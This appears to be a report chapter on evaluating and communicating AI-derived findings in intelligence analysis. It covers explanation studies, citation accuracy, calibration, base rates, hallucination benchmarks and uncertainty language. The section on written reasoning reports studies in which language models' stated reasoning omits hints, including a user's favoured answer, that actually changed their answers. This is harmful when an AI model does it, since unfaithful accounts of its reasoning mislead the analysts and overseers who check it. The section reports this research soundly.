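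The analysts with descriptions misunderstood the system significantly less often (p = 0.005) and had significantly fewer pauses of more than three minutes (p = 0.009). The paper also concludes that transparency improved their reasoning, but the evidence is weaker. All 10 analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case. The groups were also tiny, the study used only one scenario, and a researcher operated Pan for the analysts because of the pandemic. Even so, the study tested the effect of telling analysts where the tool looked, which attribution charts omit and which analysts need to know to interpret an empty result.

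CISpaces, a tool funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, helps analysts build an explanation of events. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool combines argument maps, Bayesian analysis of reports from many people, and records of provenance. An argument map shows which evidence supports a claim and which counts against it. Bayesian analysis updates the probability of a claim as reports arrive.

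A simplified calculation shows why it is useful to combine provenance records with argument maps. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the valves are for a missile, and two informants, each right 80% of the time, both say that they are. If the informants are independent, the first report raises the probability to 50% and the second raises it to 80%. But if the provenance record shows that the second informant was only repeating what the first told him, the probability stays at 50%. The analyst could record this on the argument map as an objection to counting the reports separately, so that a reviewer could see why she did not use the higher figure.

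Toniolo and colleagues conclude from an evaluation with intelligence analysts that CISpaces improves performance and that analysts would intend to use it in their daily work. The main drawback was that it did not meet their organisations' standards for input and output. The team was evaluating its own early prototype, and people who intend to use a tool may not once they have to convert every report into its format. But the analysts compared CISpaces with the software they already used, so their interest is more informative than a favourable opinion of an unfamiliar idea.

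### Citations from a language model

When an LLM summarises reports, its citations show the analyst where each claim supposedly came from. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of such citations in 14 models on 130 research questions. The models worked as "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with references. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

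More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

These figures may make the citations look worse than they are. The LLM that judged whether citations supported the text had been calibrated against human review, but it counted uncertain cases as failures. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. Other tests gave different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78%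 to 94%, and a 2026 one on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because results vary this much and newer models have since been released, an agency has to measure how often its own system's citations support its claims.

A claim with a bad citation may still be supported by the model's material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which examines research tools built from several cooperating models, distinguishes claims that the material does not support from supported claims whose citations are missing or incomplete. An analyst should delete the first kind but can keep the second if she finds the right reference. She has to check the material to tell which kind she has. Even a perfect citation shows only that a report contains the claim, and the informant behind the report may be lying.

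### Written reasoning

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. They add a hint to a question, find the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

A model's reasoning often does not acknowledge a hint that affected its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that anyone can download. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from well under half in some models to the great majority in others. Tests of two earlier models in 2025 had found low rates. Hints that a user favoured a particular answer were among those acknowledged least often, which matters to an analyst whose minister has a known opinion. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in more than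 half of the cases where a hint had an effect, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, so an analyst who reads only the answer would miss it. Young notes that classifying the same cases in different ways moved the overall rate by up to 13 percentage points.

A model's written reasoning is still useful if the analyst treats it as an argument for the answer and not as a record of how the model reached it. She can check whether each step follows and whether the reports support it, as she would with a colleague's draft. To find out what influenced the answer, she would do better to change the question, as in the landing-craft example, or change the evidence, and see whether the answer changes.

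### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations are meant to calibrate people's trust in a system by showing them its reasons, so that they accept its output when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. This depends on people using explanations to catch errors, but they may instead take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they contained no meaningful new information.

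Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of these facts wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw an LLM's explanation of the answer.

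| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Average time per answer judged correctly | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
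| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows are derived from the first two, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups, because most answers were right and the people who read explanations accepted nearly all of those. But the people who read explanations missed more than half of the errors, and they trusted the system more than the other groups did.

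The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the LLM to justify each answer, but told participants in the explanation group that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. These participants also could not open the article. An explanation that gave the arguments for and against an answer might have done less harm.

Kim and colleagues used more realistic explanations, generated in advance with commercial LLM products, in an experiment with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on an LLM's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations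 for wrong answers did so.

In a third experiment, explanations made no detectable difference to reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. People used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and 36% when they saw neither, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Some participants apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence, though this did not measurably harm their decisions on the eight claims tested.

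*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Each participant saw four styles of explanation, with four alerts for each style. They were right 65% of the time with a display of the system's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale and 78% with a counterfactual, which showed what would have changed the recommendation. A hybrid that showed confidence first and a rationale on request did best, at 82%, though not significantly better than the counterfactual. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

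This is useful evidence about which style of explanation to choose, but not about whether to provide explanations, because every group received them. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. The paper's "trust calibration" score measures how much people trust automation, so the hybrid's higher score shows more trust, which may not have been warranted.

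A 2016 study that the National Academies describe offers better evidence for explanations. People in the study worked with an automated agent. When the display included the agent's reasoning, correct use of its advice rose by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice rose by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct rejection by a further 14%. So people can use a system's reasons to catch its errors, but the later experiments show that an agency can't assume they will.

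### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's answer against the benefit of being right. Many will accept the answer if checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, but more will check if the explanation makes checking much easier.

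Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, using a simulated AI that helped participants find the exit of a maze. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. Anyone can verify the exit of a maze, so the results apply more readily to puzzles, which have answers that can be checked, than to mysteries.

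This account fits the experiments with text reasonably well. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely help people and machines perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants could compare the answer with the passages, whereas the LLM's explanation gave them another machine's assessment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) uses the experiment by Kim and colleagues to draw the same distinction between features that make an answer easier to verify and features that make it seem more authoritative.

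An analyst may not check a claim if doing so takes a few minutes longer. Suppose an LLM's draft contains 30 cited claims and she has an hour to check them. If each citation opens a long report that takes five minutes to search, she can check 12. If each citation opens at the relevant passage, with the original text beside the translation, and each check takes two minutes, she can check all 30.

Quick checks can miss context, however. A system that selects the supporting passage may leave out the next paragraph, in which the informant admits he was guessing. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages worked about as well as the full article for simple facts. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, accuracy was somewhat lower with passages, though the difference was not statistically significant. An agency could reduce the risk by having the tool show the surrounding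 text and search separately for passages that contradict the claim. For the few claims on which the assessment depends, the analyst should still read the whole report.

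## What a tool's scores and error rates mean in analytical work

An analyst can check the messages a tool shows her, but not the ones it leaves out. To judge what it may have missed, she depends on its error rates, which come from tests on other material. These rates are easy to misread, mainly because intelligence agencies tend to look for rare things.

### A day's messages at two settings

Suppose an agency intercepts 100,000 messages a day, and 100 of them concern smuggled missile parts. The base rate, the share of messages that are relevant, is one in 1,000. The agency's triage tool scores every message and flags those that score above a threshold, which its engineers can set low (setting A) or high (setting B).

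Recall is the share of relevant messages that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant messages that the tool flags. Accuracy is the share of all messages that it sorts correctly. The last column of the table shows a useless tool that never flags anything.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
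| Relevant messages flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 99,900 | 999 | about 100 | 0 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 8% | 37.5% | – |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.86% | 99.90% |

The useless tool has the highest accuracy, just as a system that predicted "no attack" every day would almost always be right.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, setting A produces 11 false alarms for every relevant message it finds, because only one message in 1,000 is relevant. If one in ten were relevant, the same tool at the same setting would find 9,000 relevant messages and raise 900 false alarms, so its precision would be 91%. An agency therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim of high precision unless it also knows the base rate. People also confuse recall with precision. Setting A catches 90% of the relevant messages, but only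 about one in 12 of the messages it flags is relevant.

A tool with low precision can still be useful. At setting A, about one flagged message in 12 is relevant, compared with one in 1,000 messages picked at random.

### How much the analyst can read

If the analysts have time to read 160 messages a day and pick them at random from those flagged, they will find about 13 relevant ones at setting A and 60 at setting B. If they can read 1,089, they will find 90 at setting A. Setting B flags only 160 messages, so the other 929 would be unflagged, and reading them would add less than one relevant message on average. Setting B finds more relevant messages until the analysts can read about 730 a day, after which setting A finds more.

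*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, presents a mathematical model of this situation. It distinguishes a system's performance, or how well it does a narrow task, from its effectiveness, or whether it serves the purpose behind the task. For a self-driving car, performance is how often the camera system recognises a stop sign, and effectiveness is how often the car stops at one.

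In their model, the number of useful items an analyst can expect to find depends on whether she gets to the end of the flagged pile:

- If she can't read everything flagged, she finds (precision × items read).
- If she can, she finds (recall × all useful items), plus the few that turn up when she reads unflagged items at random.

The model by Ish and colleagues calculates how many useful items an analyst will find, and so how many she will miss, for each amount of time she might spend reading. This avoids having to put a price on a missed message. An advertising company can price both kinds of error in dollars, but an intelligence agency can't, because a false missile warning disrupts a day and a missed one leads to deaths.

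Accuracy can mislead a buyer. In one invented example, an imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to review 100. She finds three useful images a day with a system that is 98% accurate, but only one with a system that is 99% accurate.

Other standard performance measures don't settle the choice either, because they leave out reading time. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 0.15 for setting A and 0.46 for setting B. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of irrelevant messages the tool correctly ignores, is 94.5% for A and 80% for B. An agency would choose B if it used F1 and A if it used balanced accuracy, regardless of how many analysts were available to read the messages.

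According to Ish and colleagues, the best threshold under most conditions is the one at which the tool flags exactly as many items as the analyst can read. The main condition is that each further batch of flagged items contains a smaller share of useful ones, which is normally true if the scores rank items sensibly. An analyst who can read 500 messages would find about 41 useful ones at setting A and 60 at setting B. A threshold between the two, at which the tool flags 500, should let her find at least 71. So if a team loses staff or takes on another subject, somebody needs to move the threshold, even though the tool hasn't changed.

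This model assumes that the analyst chooses at random among flagged items. If the tool lists messages in order of score and she starts from the top, she will read the same 160 messages at both settings and find 60 each time. Showing the ranking is therefore an easy improvement that makes the threshold matter much less. Ish and colleagues list other simplifications. Real reports vary in value, an analyst can often tell from the first lines whether one is worth finishing, and warnings arrive one at a time instead of in a daily batch.

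### When the tool finds nothing

Ish and colleagues ask how an analyst should interpret a lack of imagery supporting an assessment if only a machine examines most satellite images. The answer depends on recall. Suppose a shipment of missile parts would generate three relevant messages. If the tool's misses are independent of each other, it would miss all three about 0.1% of the time at setting A and about 6% at setting B. Finding no messages at setting A would therefore be strong evidence that there was no shipment, while at B it would be weaker evidence.

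However, the misses may well not be independent. If the smugglers use the same code word in all three messages, a tool that misses one will probably miss the others. In the worst case, the chance of missing the whole shipment equals the chance of missing one message, which is 10% at setting A and 40% at setting B.

Recall is also the hardest of these rates to measure, because somebody has to find the relevant messages that the tool missed. At setting A, ten of them are among 98,911 unflagged messages. A linguist who read 1,000 of those at random would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten. At setting B, with 40 missed messages, the chance would still be 67%. Finding no relevant messages in a sample of 1,000 is therefore poor evidence that the tool misses few of them.

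Engineers usually measure recall on old messages that people have already labelled, and the result is less certain when few of those messages are relevant. If a tool finds nine out of ten relevant messages, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 60% to nearly 100%. Ish and colleagues advise buyers to ask for such a range. They also warn about reading many rates at once. If a supplier gives separate figures for ten types of tank, each with a 95% range, there may be a 40% chance that at least one true figure lies outside its range.

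### Four roles, four kinds of error

Ish and colleagues distinguish four roles for AI in intelligence analysis. One is triage, which they call information prioritisation, where false alarms waste an analyst's time. Another is collection support, which means directing the gathering of new intelligence, for example by using intercepted messages to decide where to point a camera. Errors in collection support waste camera time, so a similar calculation is possible, though a mistake might also put an aircraft at risk.

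In automated analysis, a system changes or adds to the data without supervision, as when it transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted calls. Its errors can lead to false beliefs. Nobody can say in general how much harm a false belief does, because that depends on what a minister does with it and what would have happened otherwise. When such a system writes whole reports, Ish and colleagues suggest judging those reports by the same standards as human analysts' reports.

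The remaining role is evaluation support, in which a system assesses the intelligence process itself, perhaps by scoring finished reports for objectivity. Its errors can affect which programmes grow and who gets promoted. Ish and colleagues show that a system as accurate as the people it replaces may still not be good enough, because it can review many more reports. Suppose human reviewers wrongly mark down 5% of objective reports and have time to review 200 such reports a year. They will mark down ten unfairly. A system with the same error rate that reviews 10,000 will mark down 500, and the office that hears appeals will need more staff.

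People and machines with equal error rates can also make different errors. People may do worse on badly lit images, and machines on crowded ones. If the vehicles that matter most move at night or park in crowded depots, an agency can't tell from the overall rate whether to prefer the person or the machine.

One product can play several roles. A triage tool that flags a message and shows an English summary both prioritises and analyses information, so the analyst needs to know how often it misses messages and how often its summaries are wrong.

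### What a score of 0.9 means

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Suppose it answers 500 questions and gives each answer one of two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is (200/500 × 0.15) + (300/500 × 0) = 0.06. Although 0.06 looks small, all of the error is in the answers the analyst is most likely to accept without checking, so the table is more informative for her than the summary.

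A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to an analyst. Suppose a model answers 330 of 500 questions correctly, or 66%. If it gave every answer a confidence of 66%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the analyst tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Relevant messages are rare, so engineers often build a classifier's training set so that half the examples are relevant. Suppose a score of 0.9 was well calibrated on that set, so nine out of ten messages with this score were relevant. Since the set contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, this score must be nine times as common among relevant messages as among irrelevant ones.

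Now suppose the agency uses the classifier where one message in 100 is relevant. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are relevant and 9,900 are not. If 9% of the relevant messages score 0.9, there are nine of them. The share among irrelevant messages is a ninth of that, or 1%, which adds 99. Nine of the 108 messages that score 0.9 are therefore relevant, so the score now means about an 8% chance, or one in 12, that a message is relevant. At the smuggling case's base rate of one in 1,000, the chance is less than 1%.

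This calculation assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that relevant and irrelevant messages each look as they did in training. If that holds, an engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores. The correction doesn't change their order, so a tool with badly inflated scores may still rank messages well. An analyst can reasonably use such a tool to decide what to read first, but she shouldn't copy its scores into an assessment as likelihoods.

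### When the material changes

An error rate measures how a tool performed on the material used to test it. Ish and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies tanks in images. The test images may have lacked one of the adversary's models, or the adversary may field a new model after the system is in use. They also note that spam filters are difficult to test because few people will share their private email. One of the larger public collections comes from employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after a fraud, and it's hard to know how well their messages represent other people's. Developers who lack clearance to see intercepted messages have a similar problem.

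Data drift, a change in the material over time, can take different forms that look alike to the analyst. If the smugglers become less active and send 20 relevant messages a day instead of 100, setting A will find 18 of them and still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Precision falls from 8% to under 2%, even though the tool works as well as before.

Suppose instead that the smugglers still send 100 messages, but half of these use new vocabulary, and the tool catches only 20% of that half. It now finds 55 relevant messages, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 55%. The number of flagged messages has fallen only from 1,089 to 1,054, which nobody is likely to notice. An analyst who read all of them would notice fewer relevant ones, but she would see the same thing if the tool were working normally and the smugglers had sent only 61 messages. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check the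 messages the tool didn't flag, or learn the new vocabulary from another source.

Ish and colleagues recommend regularly re-evaluating a system with fresh test data and checking whether analysts still use it as planned and still have as much time for it. Systems that keep learning from their users need more frequent tests, because further training can make some systems worse before it makes them better.

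### Errors in a chain

When one system's output is the next one's input, the error rates of the separate steps can understate the error rate of the whole process. For example, a tool might transcribe a telephone call, translate the transcript and summarise the translation. If each step preserves the key fact 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the fact survives all three steps in about 73% of calls (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 95% per step, it survives in about 86%.

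The real figure could be higher or lower. A translation model may use context to correct a wrong word in the transcript. But the later steps may do worse on faulty input than they did in tests with clean input. The summariser can also turn a garbled translation into smooth English, removing the oddness that would have made a linguist suspicious.

Confidence scores have the same weakness, because a classifier scores only the translated text. In the triage case, suppose the translation model garbles the important words in 20 of the 100 relevant messages, and setting A catches 90% of the well-translated messages but only 30% of the garbled ones. It will find 78 relevant messages instead of 90. The agency would discover this only by testing the whole process, from the original message to the final flag.

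### An adversary who knows about the tool

The material can drift without anyone intending it, but an adversary can also change it on purpose. Ish and colleagues assume that nobody is attacking the system, though they consider attacks a realistic concern. They think more basic research may be needed before a model like theirs can account for attacks.

The tool's 90% recall is an average over many senders, most of whom were not trying to evade it. The tool will catch almost none of the messages from a smuggler who learns which phrases it misses and uses only those. If he sends only a few messages, the average will barely change.

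Smugglers can also send decoys. At setting B, the analysts read all 160 flagged messages and find 60 relevant ones. If the smugglers add 640 harmless messages written to trigger the tool, it will flag 800. Analysts who still have time to read only 160, chosen at random, will find about 12 relevant ones, so the smugglers will have hidden most of their traffic without changing their real messages. Raising the threshold won't help if the decoys score as high as the real messages, though a crude flood of similar messages would be easy to notice.

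An agency should treat a measured error rate as an estimate for ordinary conditions, and expect a higher one against an opponent who has had time to study the tool. It also has a reason to keep the tool's thresholds and test results secret, though its own analysts need to know them.

### How often language models guess

An LLM usually gives an answer without a score, so it matters a good deal whether it will say when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each has one short answer, such as a name or a date. The model has no documents or search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response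 as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

What the company calls the "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This error rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

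In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from its AA-Omniscience benchmark that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate that autumn, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions correct. The benchmark's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable 5.1. These figures allow a rough estimate of how Carbon and Fable 5.1 would do on 1,000 questions.

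| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | about 585 |
| Incorrect | about 220 | about 45 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 100 | about 370 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | about 24% | about 7% |

The last row is closest to what an analyst wants to know when she has an answer in front of her. It corresponds to precision in triage, and the share of all questions answered correctly corresponds roughly to recall. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but an answer from Carbon is more likely to be right. As with settings A and B, the choice depends on the use. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If wrong answers counted three times as much as right ones, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Fable 5.1 would be more useful if a specialist were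 going to review every answer and catch the mistakes.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, since only three scored above zero. The highest accuracy then was 39%, so models have improved a great deal in a year.

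Newer models have not all become more cautious. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the rate rose 14 points to 50% when Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, even though the net score improved by seven points. An agency that upgrades to a model with a higher net score may therefore get one that guesses more.

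The way developers score models may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most rankings count only correct answers, so a model that guesses looks better than one that declines to answer when uncertain. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, guessing gains it a tenth of a point on average, while declining gains nothing. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, as in the net score, guessing raises the average score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its older models on a different test, one declined to answer 52% of the questions and the other 1%.

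These rates don't apply directly to an analyst's work. The benchmark tests what a model remembers, whereas an analyst usually gives the model reports to work from. A model that guesses when its memory fails might also invent something when the reports don't contain the answer, but this test doesn't measure that. Its questions come from published sources on mostly commercial and academic subjects, and models do better in some fields than in others, so a good overall rate may not hold for a foreign army's order of battle. Every question is a puzzle with a known answer, so the test provides no comparable rate for mysteries.

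## How to report AI-derived findings and their uncertainty to decision-makers

A minister who reads an assessment rarely sees the precision, recall or hallucination rate of the tools behind it. The analyst has to use these figures to tell the minister how likely a judgement is to be true and how firmly the evidence supports it. This is easy to get wrong because three different quantities look like measures of certainty.

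### Score, likelihood and confidence

The model's score is the number it attaches to its output, such as the 0.80 that the triage tool gave the message about valves. The likelihood is the probability that the analyst's judgement is true, given everything she knows. Analytic confidence is her rating of how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. A low likelihood can go with high confidence. For example, the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, and anyone who has checked the die can be very confident of that figure.

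British analysts state likelihood using the terms in the Probability Yardstick, which divides the scale into seven ranges. The UK government says analysts use words because most of their judgements aren't based on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. American analysts have a similar scale in ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards.

| British term | Range | American term | Range |
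|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

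The scales differ enough to confuse allies who share assessments. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one. The British ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is exactly 50% has to decide whether to treat it as above or below even.

British analysts express confidence with an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. They consider the information base (the sources), analytical rigour (how they examined the information), and complexity and volatility (how the subject affects the assessment, for example when events move quickly). They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. American analysts also use confidence levels, but Directive 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because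 readers may confuse the two.

### One message, from score to sentence

Suppose a data scientist looks up past messages that scored about 0.80 and finds that only one in 12 concerned missile parts. The model is poorly calibrated for this material, and a score of 0.80 means a chance of about 8%. An analyst who matched the raw score to the Yardstick would write "highly likely" about something that was probably untrue.

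She looks for other evidence and finds a customs record for the shipment, which lists valves of a type used in rocket engines. She estimates that such a record is 20 times as common when a flagged message concerns missile parts as when it doesn't. The odds were 1 to 11 before she found the record, so they are now 20 to 11, which is a probability of about 65%. The Yardstick's term for this is "likely".

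The figure of 20 is only her estimate. If the true figure were 10, the probability would be 48%, a "realistic possibility". If it were 40, the probability would be 78%, which falls in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely". Her confidence rating should reflect this. The information base is thin, since it consists of one intercepted message and a customs record that nobody has verified. Her analysis was more rigorous, because she asked a linguist to check the translation and considered whether the valves were for a water plant. But the smugglers could still change their plans before Tuesday. She rates her confidence as low and writes:

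> The valves due at the port on Tuesday are likely to be for a missile. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one intercepted message and one unverified customs record. Inspecting the shipment would raise our confidence.

The score of 0.80 doesn't appear. The likelihood already accounts for the tool's known error rate, since the one in 12 came from that rate. If the analyst also lowered her confidence because the tool is often wrong, she would be counting the same weakness twice. But doubts about whether the error rate still holds, perhaps because the smugglers have changed their vocabulary since the tests, belong under confidence.

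Hughes and colleagues propose a more standardised conversion. Analysts would start with several technical measures, such as precision and recall at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would inform both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement. One rating is easy to pass along a reporting chain, but it loses information. For example, it can't show that, at setting A, a flag from the triage tool is weak evidence of a shipment, while a lack of flags can be strong evidence that there isn't one.

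### How senior officials reacted to AI-derived findings

Hughes and colleagues also studied how decision-makers react to such findings. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies discussed a fictional election security crisis. The officials received assessments based on results from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

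The officials questioned these findings much more closely than is typical for other intelligence. A minority asked about the system's past performance and how its makers had trained and evaluated it. All were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that people can't interpret and wanted corroboration from interpretable sources. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They thought an AI-derived finding could trigger an investigation or direct further collection, but could not by itself justify high-stakes action.

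Distinguishing events from causes is sensible. A classifier might show that 4,000 accounts posted the same false claim about polling stations within an hour, and people could check this by reading the posts. To show that a foreign government ordered the campaign, analysts would need other evidence, such as payments or intercepted instructions. Seeking corroboration is also sensible if the second source is independent. If the same model translated both the posts and the message that seems to confirm them, one error could affect both.

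AI does not clearly deserve more scrutiny than other sources. A classifier with a measured error rate may be better understood than an informant the agency has never met, such as the source of the reports of mobile laboratories in Iraq. Officials might do better to question informants' reports as closely as they question a classifier's results.

Sixteen people discussing one scenario can't show how decision-makers behave in general. Hughes and colleagues report no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise does not measure how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI. They warn that being observed by researchers may have changed how participants behaved. They also expect officials to want less assurance as they get used to AI, although familiarity alone wouldn't make officials' trust better calibrated.

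### Whether refusing AI breaches the standards

Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency can breach the British analytic standards by declining to use AI. PHIA expects analysts to base assessments on all sources of available and relevant information, but agencies hold more information than analysts can read. If AI finds relevant information that other methods miss, an agency that refuses to use AI fails to be comprehensive.

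In the triage case, the strength of this argument depends on what the tool is compared with. The fair comparison is with the keyword searches and tips from colleagues that analysts already use. With the tool at setting B, analysts would find 60 relevant messages a day by reading 160 of the day's 100,000. If their existing methods found 58 of those 60, refusing the tool would mean missing only two a day. The argument is much stronger if the alternative is reading 160 messages at random, which would turn up a relevant one about once a week, but analysts don't choose messages that way.

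Whether refusing to use an AI tool breaches the standard depends on what "available" means. If it means everything the agency holds, analysts have never met the standard and wouldn't meet it with AI either, since even good tools miss messages. If it means what analysts can find in the time they have, a better tool makes more information available, and refusing it can be a breach, but only if there is evidence that the tool finds more than existing methods do. Hughes and colleagues include this condition in the body of their study but not in their summary, where they warn more generally against choosing not to use AI.

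The argument also applies only to some uses of AI. Search, triage and translation can widen coverage, but an LLM that summarizes reports the analyst has already read does not. A tool that finds more material but leaves no usable record may make an analyst's work more comprehensive but harder to audit. The argument is therefore a good reason to test triage tools against existing methods soon, but not to adopt AI in general. PHIA also tells analysts to identify critical information gaps, so a team without a triage tool should at least tell readers how much material it has not examined.

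### How much technical detail to give

The officials in the exercise varied widely in their knowledge of AI. Those with technical expertise led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Readers without technical knowledge should always be able to understand the assessment, and those who want more should be able to ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. In the valve example, the assessment would contain the three sentences above. The annex would add that one in 12 past messages with a similar score concerned missile parts, that the tool misses about 10% of relevant messages and that a linguist checked the translation.

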